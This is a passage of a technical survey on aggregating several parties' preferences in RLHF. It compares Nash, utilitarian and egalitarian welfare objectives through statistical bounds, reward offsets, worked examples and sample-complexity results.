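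The Bradley–Terry model ties the scale of a party's rewards to how consistently the party answers, since a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of being preferred. Zhu and colleagues note that practitioners may divide rewards by a "temperature", which sets how random the choices are. If two parties care equally but one answers more erratically, a model that ignores this difference will estimate smaller rewards for that party. Utilitarian and egalitarian planners then give a party too little or too much priority because of noise in its answers. Nash welfare avoids this problem if each party's zero is right.

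Zhong and colleagues set the zero at each party's worst response. For a single prompt, party m's gain from response a is

G_m(a) = R_m(a) − min_b R_m(b)

where the minimum is over all possible responses b. Gains are never negative, and adding a constant to a party's rewards no longer matters. After this subtraction, the Nash choice doesn't depend on either the zero or the scale of anyone's rewards, while the egalitarian choice still depends on the scale. The later version of the paper replaces this reference with a fixed offset.

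### The three bounds side by side

The March 2024 version multiplies the gains without taking the M-th root, and it adds rewards where this reference averages them. It also gives a bound for what it calls "Leximin", which is only the minimum. Each bound is a multiple of C × Γ, where C is the largest coverage coefficient, over parties, of the responses that matter for the objective. With the factors from each argument written out, but without numerical constants, the bounds are:

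| Objective | Bound on the loss | Responses that C has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gains (Nash) | M × (2BL)^(M−1) × C × Γ | Best policy's and each party's worst |
| Sum of rewards (utilitarian) | M × C × Γ | Best policy's |
| Smallest gain ("Leximin") | C × Γ | Best policy's and each party's worst |

Γ shrinks at the ordinary 1/√n rate, so the bounds for all three objectives do too. The factor M in the utilitarian bound comes from adding M errors and disappears if the planner divides by M to get the average, so it is not evidence that utilitarian welfare is harder to optimize than the minimum.

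The last column shows the separation. A gain is the difference between two rewards, so an error about the worst response counts as much as an error about the chosen one. With pessimism, the only response the data must cover besides the chosen one is the response that really is worst. A poorly covered response might be even worse, but that would only increase the party's gain, so a pessimistic planner can ignore the possibility.

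Suppose that all descriptions have length 1. Along the direction of the best policy's response, the comparisons have a mean square of 0.25, so the coefficient is 1/√0.25 = 2. Along the direction of one party's worst response, the mean square is 100 times smaller, 0.0025, so the coefficient is 20. C is therefore 10 times larger for Nash welfare and the minimum than for the average. Because the loss is proportional to C/√n, keeping it the same takes 100 times as many comparisons. With the figure of 71 from the earlier example, holding C × Γ to 0.1 takes about 28,000 comparisons per party for the average and 2.8 million for the minimum. Both numbers leave out constants, so only their ratio means much.

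Adding a few comparisons with terrible responses would help only a little, because when nearly everyone rejects a response, the planner learns that it is worse but little about how much worse. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the responses wins. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons if the two responses have equal rewards and about 600 if their rewards differ by 5. The planner can reduce the 600 to about 230 in total by comparing each response with a third whose reward is halfway between theirs.

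Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a factor 1/γ for this effect, with

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

which is p(1 − p) at a reward difference of LB. At LB = 5, 1/γ is about 150. Zhong and colleagues treat B and L as constants, so the effect does not appear in the rate.

### Whether the extra coverage is necessary

The table shows a separation only between upper bounds. The paper also has a lower bound for Nash welfare. Every method has a loss of order C√(r/n) on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most C. This bound takes C as given, so it does not show that a Nash planner needs a larger C than a utilitarian one.

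The problem behind the lower bound can't separate the two objectives either, because its M parties are identical. The average, geometric mean and minimum of identical rewards are equal, so the problem is just as hard for a utilitarian planner. When r is above 1, identical parties also violate the diversity condition, so the upper bounds don't cover this problem. The proof also doesn't account for the scale of rewards, although scale matters for a product. If ten identical parties each have a gain of 0.5, an error of 0.01 in that gain changes the product by only about 0.0002.

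A small example shows that the need for data on worst responses is nevertheless real, given this choice of zero. There are two parties and three responses to one prompt. The record contains unlimited comparisons from party 2, but party 1 has compared only A with B. The planner therefore can't tell whether party 1 finds C merely as bad as B or far worse:

| Response | Party 1's reward if C is as bad as B | Party 1's reward if C is far worse | Party 2's reward |
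|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 |

If C is as bad as B, party 1 gains 1 from A and nothing from B. Nash welfare is then 1 under A and 0 under B, so A is better. If C is far worse than B, party 1 gains 5 from A and 4 from B. Nash welfare is then √5 ≈ 2.24 under A and √12 ≈ 3.46 under B, so B is better. Ranking by the minimum gives the same results, since it is 1 under A and 0 under B in the first case, and 1 under A and 3 under B in the second.

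Whichever response the planner chooses, it loses at least 1 in one of the two cases, and more comparisons between A and B can't change this. A utilitarian planner prefers B to A in both cases, because party 2 gains 2 from switching to B while party 1 loses 1. A pessimistic utilitarian planner also avoids C without needing to know how bad it is.

This difficulty comes from measuring welfare relative to a quantity that the data don't determine. The steepness of the geometric mean isn't the cause, since the minimum is Lipschitz and is affected just as much. Zhong and colleagues' bounds exclude the extreme case in the example because they assume that the comparisons vary in every direction. Under that assumption, the coefficient of any response is finite, and poor coverage of a worst response introduces a constant factor rather than a slower rate. The worked example shows that this constant can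 still be as large as 100.

The worst response is an especially awkward zero point for rewards in language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that the set of possible responses is effectively unbounded and that feedback covers only a sparse part of it. A party's worst response is probably gibberish or abuse. Developers typically use models that already write fluently to generate the responses being compared, so the feedback data will seldom include such responses.

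This zero is also open to an ethical objection. In the example, the planner switches from A to B if party 1 hates C, even though B is worse for party 1 than A and nobody proposes to use C. Strongly disliking an irrelevant option makes a party look better off under every other option, so the planner gives its remaining interests less priority.

### The size of rewards in the Nash bound

The main theorem treats a factor of (2BL)^(M−1) in the Nash bound as a constant, so the factor appears only in the appendix. Rewards lie between −BL and BL, so a gain can be as large as 2BL. When the proof replaces one party's true gain with a pessimistic estimate, it multiplies the error by the gains of the other M − 1 parties, and their product can reach (2BL)^(M−1). With B = L = 1, the factor is 2 for two parties and 512 for ten, and with BL = 5 it is a billion for ten parties.

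The factor is not evidence that Nash welfare is exponentially hard in the number of parties, because the planner can remove it by dividing every estimated gain by 2BL. This leaves the Nash choice unchanged and puts all gains between 0 and 1. The product is then within M × C × Γ / (2BL) of its best value. However, a guarantee for the product is weak when M is large, as in the bandit results of Hossain and colleagues.

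Taking the M-th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which is a more meaningful scale for measuring loss. Under pessimism, only the error at the best policy matters, so the geometric mean keeps the ordinary rate if that policy gives every party a substantial gain. If it leaves some party with a gain near zero, the rate can be much slower than the one in the bound for the product.

Comparisons are poorly suited to estimating gains near zero. A party's gain is near zero when a response is almost as bad for it as its worst response. The party then chooses between the two almost at random, so the estimated difference in reward has a standard error of about 2/√n after n comparisons. Unlike the noise in the bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, this error doesn't shrink as the gain approaches zero.

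Suppose a planner serving five parties must choose between responses X and Y. X gives four parties a gain of 1 and the fifth a gain of either 0 or 0.02. Y is known to give everyone 0.23. After 10,000 comparisons between X and the fifth party's worst response, the standard error is 0.02, so the planner can't reliably tell which gain is correct. The Nash welfare of X is 0 in one case and 0.46 in the other, so a wrong choice loses about 0.23 either way. In a version of this problem where a wrong choice loses 0.1, the planner needs about 39 million comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

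A utilitarian planner has no difficulty, because the average gain from X is 0.80 in both cases. The problem barely shows in the product, since a planner who always chooses X loses at most 0.0006. The problem also disappears if the planner can randomize, because a policy that uses X 80% of the time and Y otherwise has a Nash welfare of at least 0.47 in both cases, which is better than either response alone.

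This example suggests that Nash welfare can be harder to optimize from comparisons even when the data cover every response. The example depends on using the geometric mean and on a planner who can't mix responses. The 2024 bounds, which concern the product, neither prove nor rule out this difficulty.

### A reference policy as the zero

Zhong and colleagues mention another possible zero point, the reward that each party gets from a fixed reference policy π_ref. Party m's gain is then R_m(π) − R_m(π_ref), and the planner needs data only on how the best policy differs from π_ref. A natural choice for π_ref is the base model, which is the language model before RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard RLHF already uses this model as a reference and penalizes the new policy for drifting too far from it.

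Zhu and colleagues had shown for a single party how much a reference can improve coverage. Subtracting the same reference vector v from every description leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but can change the coverage coefficient. In their example, two responses have descriptions (1, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in the second entry, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first. The coefficient of (1, 1) is therefore infinite when v = 0, but subtracting v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and reduces the coefficient to 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common description in the data as v.

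For a utilitarian planner, the reference v only helps tighten the bound and doesn't affect the objective, so it can be whatever the data cover best. For a Nash or egalitarian planner, v is part of the objective. If v is the base model, and that model generated many of the responses in the comparisons, the data probably cover it well. All three objectives can then use the same reference and have the same coverage coefficient, so the separation in the 2024 bounds disappears.

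The same reasoning shows that the bounds can be too loose even when the zero is the worst response. They use separate coverage coefficients for the best and worst responses, although a gain depends only on the difference between the two. If a party has often compared those responses directly, its gain can be easy to estimate even when both coefficients are large.

Gains measured from a reference policy can also be negative. Because the product of two negative gains is positive, the planner has to exclude policies that make anyone worse off than the reference, and the policies that remain may all have a Nash welfare of zero. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reference policy picks a response at random, which gives each party 0.5 on average. The two parties' rewards always add up to 1, so any policy that gives one party more than 0.5 gives the other less. The remaining policies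 therefore give both parties exactly 0.5, and their Nash welfare is zero. Measuring gains from the worst response instead identifies B as the compromise.

When a policy can improve on the base model, the improvements may be small. Suppose that a party's reward under the best policy is 4 above its worst response and 0.2 above the base model. Its gain is then 4 if measured from the worst response and 0.2 if measured from the base model. If the only other party has a known gain of 1, overestimating the first party's gain by 0.1 raises the estimated Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the gains, by 0.025 when the gain is 4 and by 0.10 when it is 0.2. A well-covered reference makes the estimates more accurate, but it can also move the gains towards zero, where the geometric mean is steepest. The minimum gain changes by at most 0.1 in both cases, so egalitarian welfare benefits from better coverage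 without this added sensitivity to error.

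## The revised RLHF analysis: a fixed reward offset

In a later revision of their paper, Zhong and colleagues add the same positive constant to every party's reward instead of measuring rewards from a worst response or a reference policy. With this offset, optimizing Nash welfare has the ordinary statistical rate and requires no data on terrible responses. However, the offset can change which policy maximizes Nash welfare.

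### What changed in the revision

Party m's reward for response a to prompt s is now

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀

where the offset C₀ is greater than BL. The inner product can't fall below −BL, so every reward is at least C₀ − BL, which is positive. The offset cancels when a party compares two responses, so it has no effect on the data or on the estimates of θ_m.

The revised analysis defines the Nash objective as the geometric mean instead of the product. It also averages each party's reward over prompts before combining the parties, whereas the March 2024 version combined them on each prompt and then averaged. Suppose a policy gives two parties gains of (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another. The old objective is zero because the product is zero on both prompts. Under the new objective, each party averages 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.5, so a party's gain on one prompt can make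 up for its loss on another.

For the average, the geometric mean and the minimum alike, the revision bounds the loss by a constant times

C × Γ

Γ is still the estimation error, which shrinks at the ordinary rate, but the coverage coefficient C now depends only on the best policy. In the earlier example, where the comparisons covered one party's worst response poorly, Nash welfare needed about 2.8 million comparisons per party and the average needed 28,000. Under the new bound, both need about 28,000, ignoring constants. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly affects which policy counts as best, not how hard the rewards are to learn.

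The three coefficients have the same formula but can differ in value, because each objective has its own best policy. If the data cover the best utilitarian policy well but the best Nash policy poorly, Nash welfare is still harder to optimize from those data.

The offset also replaces the zero point that comparisons leave unknown with a convention, under which a response whose features are all zero is worth exactly C₀ to every party. Suppose responses differ in a single feature x, and two parties value them at C₀ + x and C₀ − x. Nash welfare and the minimum are both highest at x = 0. If an engineer recodes the feature as x − 0.5, all the comparison probabilities stay the same, but the rewards become C₀ + x − 0.5 and C₀ − x + 0.5, and both maxima move to x = 0.5. The average reward is C₀ for every x under both codings.

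### Why the offset limits the error

Let x and y be two lists of M rewards, all between a and b, where a is positive and y has the higher Nash welfare. The ratio N(y)/N(x) is the geometric mean of the ratios y_m/x_m, so it can't exceed their average:

N(y)/N(x) ≤ (y₁/x₁ + … + y_M/x_M) / M

Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by N(x) gives

N(y) − N(x) ≤ (N(x)/M) × [(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (y_M − x_M)/x_M]

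N(x) is at most b and every x_m is at least a. The difference in Nash welfare is therefore at most b/a times the average absolute difference in rewards. Zhong and colleagues prove this as a lemma. With their offset, the factor is

(C₀ + BL) / (C₀ − BL)

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 before the offset, C₀ = 1.1 moves them to between 0.1 and 2.1, and the factor is 21. With C₀ = 3, they lie between 2 and 4, and the factor is 2.

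The lemma's bound is itself loose. When rewards range from 0.1 to 2.1, the geometric mean's slopes with respect to all the rewards sum to at most about 2.8, reached when roughly 28% of parties have a reward of 0.1 and the rest have 2.1. When rewards range from 2 to 4, the maximum is 1.06. The number of observations grows with the square of this sum, so with an offset of 1.1, Nash welfare could need up to 8 times as many observations as the same argument requires for the average, rather than the 441 times the lemma implies.

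The factor b/a doesn't appear in the paper's main theorem, which leaves out constants. It disappears from the proof at the line that applies the lemma. As C₀ approaches BL, the stated bound on Nash welfare stays the same, but the omitted constant grows without limit. The proof also refers to a separate lower bound r₀ on the rewards, which the theorem's conditions don't include, but C₀ − BL can serve as that lower bound.

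The equal rates therefore hold only if the offset stays fixed as the data grow. Suppose one of five parties has a reward of 0 before the offset and the other four have rewards of 1. With an offset of 0.001, Nash welfare needs about 63,000 times as many observations as the average does to keep the effect of a small error in the first party's reward equally small. The multiple falls to 46 with an offset of 0.1 and to 3 with an offset of 1. Without an offset, no finite multiple is enough, and the slower Hölder rates return.

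### How the offset changes the objective

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how the average or the minimum ranks policies. It does change how the geometric mean ranks them. Suppose one policy pays two parties (1, 0) and another pays them (0.4, 0.4). With an offset c, Nash welfare prefers the first policy when

(1 + c) × c > (0.4 + c)²

which simplifies to 0.2c > 0.16, or c > 0.8. The table subtracts the offset from Nash welfare so that the rows are comparable. The last column gives the lemma's error factor for rewards that lie between 0 and 1 before the offset.

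| Offset | Nash welfare of (1, 0), less offset | Nash welfare of (0.4, 0.4), less offset | Error factor b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.400 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 0.400 | 1.33 |
| 8.5 | 0.486 | 0.400 | 1.12 |

The lopsided policy's average is 0.5, and its Nash welfare approaches that figure as the offset grows. When c is large compared with the rewards, Nash welfare is approximately

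c + average reward − (variance of rewards across parties) / (2c)

so a larger offset means a smaller penalty for inequality. The same change that makes estimation easier makes the objective more utilitarian. If the equal policy pays e to each party, with e below 0.5, the planner abandons it for (1, 0) once the offset passes e²/(1 − 2e). That threshold is 0.225 for e = 0.3 and about 2 for e = 0.45. The offset is therefore partly an ethical choice about how much total reward to give up for equality.

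Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C₀ can lead to different best policies, and state their guarantees only for a fixed C₀. They also require C₀ to exceed BL, which prevents a planner from choosing a very small offset for ethical reasons. BL is a worst-case limit on rewards, so it can be much larger than any reward a sensible policy would produce.

An offset also makes the Nash choice depend on the scale of each party's rewards. Suppose one policy gives the two parties rewards of 1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 1. Without an offset the policies tie, and they still tie if the second party's rewards double. With an offset of 3, they tie at first, but after the doubling the products of the offset rewards are 4 × 4 = 16 and 3.5 × 5 = 17.5, so the planner chooses the policy that the second party prefers. A party that answers more consistently, and so has larger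 estimated rewards, can therefore gain influence over the Nash choice.

### The simulation

Zhong and colleagues tested their method on an artificial problem with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses to each prompt. The parties form three groups of eight, with similar tastes within each group. Three of the responses each favor one group over the others, and a fourth is a compromise. Each party compares eight of the responses with the ninth on every prompt. Half the parties in each group provide n comparisons and the other half provide 2n, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000. They ran the simulation 100 times at each sample size.

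The method estimates all the parties' rewards jointly, then chooses among the 729 policies that assign one response to each prompt. It had a smaller Nash loss at every sample size than a planner that estimated each party's rewards separately. Joint estimation reduced the average error in the estimated weights from 0.622 to 0.399 at n = 150 and from 0.225 to 0.119 at n = 3,000. Two planners that pooled everyone's comparisons into a single reward model still had a substantial loss however much data they had. The Nash planner also did better than a pooled planner when judged by the average or the minimum.

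These results support separate reward functions and joint estimation, but they provide little evidence about how hard Nash welfare is to optimize. The offset is 8.5, so every party's expected reward lies between roughly 7.5 and 12 under every policy, well above zero. On that range, Nash welfare magnifies reward errors by at most 3%. Zhong and colleagues don't repeat the simulation with other offsets. They also don't optimize the average or the minimum directly, so the simulation can't show whether one objective needs more data than another. The simulation also doesn't test poor coverage, because every party has comparisons for every response.

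The offset of C₀ = 8.5 does not distort the best policy here. Before the offset, the utilitarian policy gives the three groups average rewards of 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58, while the Nash policy gives them 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58. With the offset, the inequality penalty is still large enough to rule out the utilitarian policy. Using the group averages, the same Nash policy stays best for every permitted offset up to about 18. Above that, the planner starts to favour the first group on a second prompt.

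### Distance to a target instead of welfare

A planner can also avoid the steep slope at zero by measuring loss as the distance to a target set of rewards. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) combines several objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, which play the role of parties. The planner chooses a level c, and the target set contains every list of rewards whose power mean is at least c. The planner then looks for the policy whose expected rewards, less a penalty for drifting from the original model, are closest to that set. In each round, the algorithm finds the direction from the current rewards to the target set and maximizes a weighted average of rewards, with weights set by that direction.

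Distance to a set is Lipschitz with λ = 1, because moving a point by some amount changes its distance to the set by at most that amount. The guarantee for offline comparisons therefore has the ordinary rate, with a factor for coverage, and the proof doesn't need to keep rewards away from zero. But a planner who cares about welfare itself still has to deal with its steepness near zero, where a small distance can mean a much larger loss of welfare. For p = 1/2 and equal weights, the power mean is 0.25 for rewards of (1, 0) and 0.3025 for (1, 0.01). If the target is a welfare of 0.3025, then (1, 0) is at most 0.01 away from the target set but falls short in welfare by about 0.05.

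Xiong and Singh also need a zero point. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and that a known base policy has the same expected reward on every objective. In their experiments with language models, rewards could be negative. One comparison method replaced negative rewards with zero and optimized the power mean directly. With p = 1/2, it ended up further from the target than their own method in all ten settings. When harmlessness and helpfulness had equal weight, the distances were 1.314 and 0.015. Xiong and Singh suggest that the cause may be a vanishing gradient. Replacing a negative reward with zero makes the objective flat, so a small improvement in that reward does not change the objective. An offset large enough to keep all rewards positive would avoid this.

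### An offset in deciding whom to ask

*Who Should We Listen to More?* uses an offset at an earlier stage, when developers decide whose preferences to collect. The parties are personas, individuals described by user profiles. A language model predicts which of two responses each persona would prefer, and the developers can replace only some of these predictions with human labels. They want the resulting training data to represent every persona well.

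The method measures how well the data represent a persona by the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, recorded as 0 or 1. Persona i's utility Uᵢ is 1 minus its average loss over all its comparisons, and a comparison with a human label has no loss. The method then maximizes

w₁h(U₁ + ε) + w₂h(U₂ + ε) + …

where h(u) is u^p/p, or log u when p = 0. The offset ε keeps the objective finite even for a persona with a utility of zero. The exponent p plays the same role as in the power means.

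The developers can't observe a prediction's loss before buying the label, so the method estimates it from the predictions of other language models. If the original model gives a probability q and the other models average μ, the estimated loss is

μ(1 − q)² + (1 − μ)q²

The gain from asking a persona about one comparison is then approximately

(estimated loss / number of prompts) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(p − 1)

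The method buys the label with the largest gain, updates that persona's utility and repeats. This greedy procedure exactly maximizes the estimated objective for a given budget because, for any one persona, it is best to buy the labels with the largest estimated losses first, and each purchase lowers the value of the next.

But optimality for the estimated objective doesn't guarantee optimality for the true one. If all the models make the same mistake, a badly represented persona looks well represented, and no offset can correct the error. For example, when q and μ are both 0.9 but the persona has only a 10% chance of making the predicted choice, the estimated loss is 0.09 and the true expected loss is 0.73.

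The experiments use four regional sets of survey answers and six collections of role-played personas with synthetic preferences. In the main tests, the method can reveal 20% of the labels, and a random 10% of personas form a target group. The table gives average utilities, in percent, for the collection of African personas. The "worst-off tenth" is the 10% of personas with the lowest utility under each method.

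| Method | All personas | Worst-off tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| Random choice of labels | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| Welfare method, p = 1, equal weights | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| Welfare method, p = −5, double weight on target group | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |
| Best possible choice for p = 1, all labels known in advance | 96.75 | 94.61 | 97.03 |

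The welfare method beat every competing method at this budget in all four main collections. Models trained on its labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of true labels. In a small blind test, 13 raters gave these models' responses an average rank of 2.30 out of 4, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the true labels.

Most of this improvement came from identifying which predictions were wrong, and much less came from the choice of welfare function. With equal weights, lowering p from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-off tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. In the two collections where the researchers compared four combinations of p and target weight, the results after training differed by at most 0.13 points on every measure, while the method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points.

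A likely reason is that no large group of personas starts near zero utility. Even a model that knows nothing and predicts 50% for every choice has a Brier loss of 0.25, and so a utility of 0.75. The worst-off tenth of African personas begins at about 0.77 and the average persona at 0.82, a range where all the power means are close to linear.

The offset further weakens the priority for the worse-off. The main experiments fix ε at 0.5, so they don't measure this effect, but it can be calculated from the formula for the gain. With p = −5 and no offset, the same improvement counts 44% more for a persona at 0.77 than for one at 0.82. Setting ε to 0.5 reduces this difference to 25%. At p = 0, the difference falls from 6% to 4%. With this offset, p would have to be about −9 to restore the 44% difference.

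A planner can therefore compensate for the loss of priority by lowering p. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves that, for any fixed ε and positive weights, a sufficiently negative p selects the allocation that maximizes the lowest utility, provided only one allocation does so. In the example with (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), Nash welfare is higher for the first policy at an offset of 3. With p = −2, however, the power mean is 3.394 for the first policy and 3.400 for the second, so the equal policy ranks higher again.

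## Maximizing the reward of the worst-off party

Unlike the geometric mean, the minimum needs no offset, because its error shrinks at the ordinary rate even when some party has zero reward. But independent errors don't cancel in the minimum as they do in the average. When several parties are nearly tied for the lowest reward, the estimated minimum usually comes from a party whose reward the planner has underestimated.

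### Bias in the estimated minimum

Suppose a policy gives 100 parties the same reward. The planner has 100 observations from each party, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, so each party's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The estimated average uses all 10,000 observations and has a standard error of 0.005. The estimated minimum is the lowest of the 100 estimates. On average, the lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the estimated minimum is about 0.125 too low. Its standard deviation is only about 0.02, so it is almost always too low.

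Reducing this bias to 0.005 would take about 630 times as many observations. In general, if σ is the standard error of one party's estimate, the bias with M tied parties is at most σ√(2 ln M), while the standard error of the average is σ/√M. Estimating the minimum as accurately as the average may therefore take up to 2M ln M times as many observations. This multiple does not depend on the target error, so the two errors shrink at the same rate as observations are added, although the minimum's error has a larger constant.

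If one party is clearly worse off than the rest, the bias disappears, because the estimated minimum is then that party's estimate. Its standard error is 0.05. A planner who knew in advance which party was worst off could use all 10,000 observations on that party and get a standard error of 0.005, the same as for the average. Much of the extra difficulty of estimating the minimum comes from not knowing which party is worst off.

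The bias can change the planner's choice because it is larger for some policies than for others. Suppose policy A gives all 100 parties 0.50, while policy B gives one party 0.42 and everyone else 0.90. The estimated minimum is typically about 0.375 under A and 0.42 under B, so an egalitarian planner chooses B about four times in five, which lowers the true minimum by 0.08. The error disfavors the policy that treats everyone equally. Pessimism doesn't help, because it lowers both scores by the same margin. Fresh observations of the party that looks worst off under A would help, because they would show that its reward is close to 0.50.

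Unequal amounts of data make the problem worse. Suppose one of the 100 tied parties has only four observations, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.25. The standard error of the average rises only from 0.005 to 0.0056, but the bias of the minimum grows from 0.125 to about 0.175. If that party is instead clearly the worst off, the standard error of the minimum is 0.25, about 45 times that of the average.

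### Ties and confidence intervals

For two parties, the minimum can be written as

min(R₁, R₂) = (R₁ + R₂)/2 − |R₁ − R₂|/2

The minimum of two rewards has a kink where they are equal. Ordinary confidence intervals rely on welfare being nearly linear in the rewards over the range of the estimation error, so that normally distributed errors in the rewards produce a normally distributed error in welfare. This approximation fails at the kink, however small the errors are. With two tied parties whose estimates are equally accurate, the estimated minimum has a skewed distribution, and its bias is 0.56 times the standard error of one estimate. Both the bias and the standard error shrink as data accumulate, but their ratio stays the same.

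An analyst who ignores this would report the lowest estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. With 100 tied parties, that interval contains the true minimum only if none of the 100 estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too low. This happens with probability 0.975^100, or about 8%, and more data doesn't raise it.

Exact ties are rare, but differences in reward much smaller than a standard error have nearly the same effect. The analyst can't simply correct for the bias, because adding 0.125 would be right if all 100 parties were tied but 0.125 too much if one were clearly the worst off, and the data may not show which is the case. Hirano and Porter (2012) proved in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* that when a quantity has a kink of this kind, no estimator is unbiased for all the nearby possibilities, even in large samples.

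An interval around the estimated minimum can still be valid if it extends further above the estimate than below it. The estimated minimum is never higher than the estimate for the party that is truly worst off, so it can be too high only if that party's estimate is too high. Extending the interval 1.96 standard errors below the estimated minimum is enough to allow for this error. The estimated minimum can be too low because of an error in any of the 100 parties' estimates, so the interval has to extend 3.48 standard errors above it. In the example, the interval runs from 0.10 below the estimated minimum to 0.17 above it, and it has at least 95% coverage whether or not the parties are tied.

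### The soft minimum

Another response is to replace the minimum with a smooth function. The soft minimum with sharpness β is

S_β = −(1/β) × ln[(e^(−βR₁) + … + e^(−βR_M)) / M]

As β approaches 0 it tends to the average, and as β grows it tends to the minimum. The largest exponential in the bracket belongs to the worst-off party, and the average of M positive terms lies between the largest term divided by M and the largest term itself. Taking logarithms gives

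min ≤ S_β ≤ min + (ln M)/β

The gap is zero when all rewards are equal and approaches its limit when one party is far below the rest.

The slope of S_β in party i's reward is e^(−βRᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all parties. The slopes are positive and add up to 1, so the soft minimum is Lipschitz with the same constant as the minimum. Unlike the minimum's slopes, they change gradually. With rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the minimum puts all its weight on the first party, and an error of 0.02 in one estimate can move it all to the second. With β = 10, the soft minimum weights the parties 0.525 and 0.475, and the same error only swaps these two numbers. When developers train a model by small steps along the slope of the objective, this gradual change keeps training from jumping back and forth between nearly tied parties.

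For a fixed β, ordinary confidence intervals for S_β also become valid in large samples. In the example with 100 tied parties and β = 10, the estimated soft minimum is only about 0.0125 too low and has a standard error of about 0.005. However, the interval is for S_β, which can exceed the true minimum by up to 0.46 when one party is far below the others. Reducing this maximum gap to 0.05 requires β = 92. With β that large, an estimation error of 0.05 changes a party's exponential by a factor of 100, so the lowest few estimates dominate again. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024), a paper on limits to estimation accuracy, describes a related trade-off, in which an analyst replaces a non-smooth quantity with smooth approximations, accepting some approximation error.

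The soft minimum can't improve the worst-case rate. If one party is clearly the worst off, nearly all the weight falls on that party, so no errors cancel. A lower bound for maximizing the minimum applies to every method, including those that use the soft minimum.

### Learning one predictor for many groups

Research on multi-distribution learning provides such a lower bound and a method that nearly attains it. The learner chooses from a set H of predictors, such as classifiers, and each of M parties has its own distribution of cases. A party's reward is 1 minus the predictor's average loss on its cases. The goal is to bring the worst-off party's reward within ε of the best that any predictor in H could achieve.

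For the average, the parties don't have to be treated separately. The learner can draw a party at random for each observation, which amounts to sampling from one mixed distribution, and needs about ln|H|/ε² observations in total, where |H| is the number of predictors. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that the worst-off party's reward takes

(ln|H| + M ln(M/δ)) / ε²

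observations in total, up to constants, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, with a slightly smaller logarithm.

This result depends on adaptive sampling, in which the learner decides whose cases to observe next after seeing the results so far. If the learner instead draws the same number of observations from every party in one batch, the known guarantee needs about M ln|H|/ε². A party with a difficult task may need ln|H|/ε² observations of its own, and a learner who fixes the budget in advance doesn't know which party that will be. The table takes ln|H| = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, without constants:

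| Parties | Average | Worst-off party, adaptive sampling | Worst-off party, one equal batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 105,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 176,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 12.3 million | 1 billion |

With 100 parties, maximizing the worst-off party's reward takes less than twice as many observations as maximizing the average reward. With 10,000 parties, it takes 123 times as many, though only about 1,230 per party.

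The method of Haghtalab and colleagues treats learning as a game between a learner, who chooses predictors, and an opponent, who puts weights on the parties. In each round, the learner draws an observation from a party picked according to the current weights, uses it to test every predictor, and shifts probability towards those with lower loss. The opponent moves weight towards the parties with higher loss, which requires at least one observation from each party, so a batch of at least M observations. The batch doesn't depend on the current weights or predictors, so the learner can reuse it in later rounds. The learner therefore draws new batches less often than single observations, and the numbers of observations needed for the two updates add instead of multiplying. The final policy is a random mixture of the predictors used during the game.

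A small example shows why the extra term, which grows with M, can't be avoided. A fallback policy is known to give each of 100 parties a reward of 0.45. A new policy gives everyone 0.50, except that one unknown party may get only 0.40. Whether or not that party exists, an egalitarian planner loses 0.05 by choosing the wrong policy. If observations have a standard deviation of 0.5, a simple test that errs at most 5% of the time in each case takes about 600 observations from every party, or 60,000 in total. Adaptive sampling can reduce this figure, but the planner can't skip many parties, because the one with the low reward may be among them. A utilitarian planner needs no data, since the new policy's average reward is at least 0.499.

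An infinite H needs a different measure of complexity. For yes-or-no predictors, this is usually the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the predictors in H can label in every possible way. For such an H, the 2022 method needed an additional dM/ε observations. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan et al., 2023) removed this term and reached (d + M)/ε², which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, M = 100 and ε = 0.1, this cuts the requirement from about 1.1 million observations to 110,000.

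*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reached nearly the same bound and concludes that learning for several distributions is "no harder" than learning for one. This is fair when d is much larger than M. But when there are many parties and a simple set of predictors, the M/ε² term dominates, and optimizing the minimum requires more data than optimizing the average.

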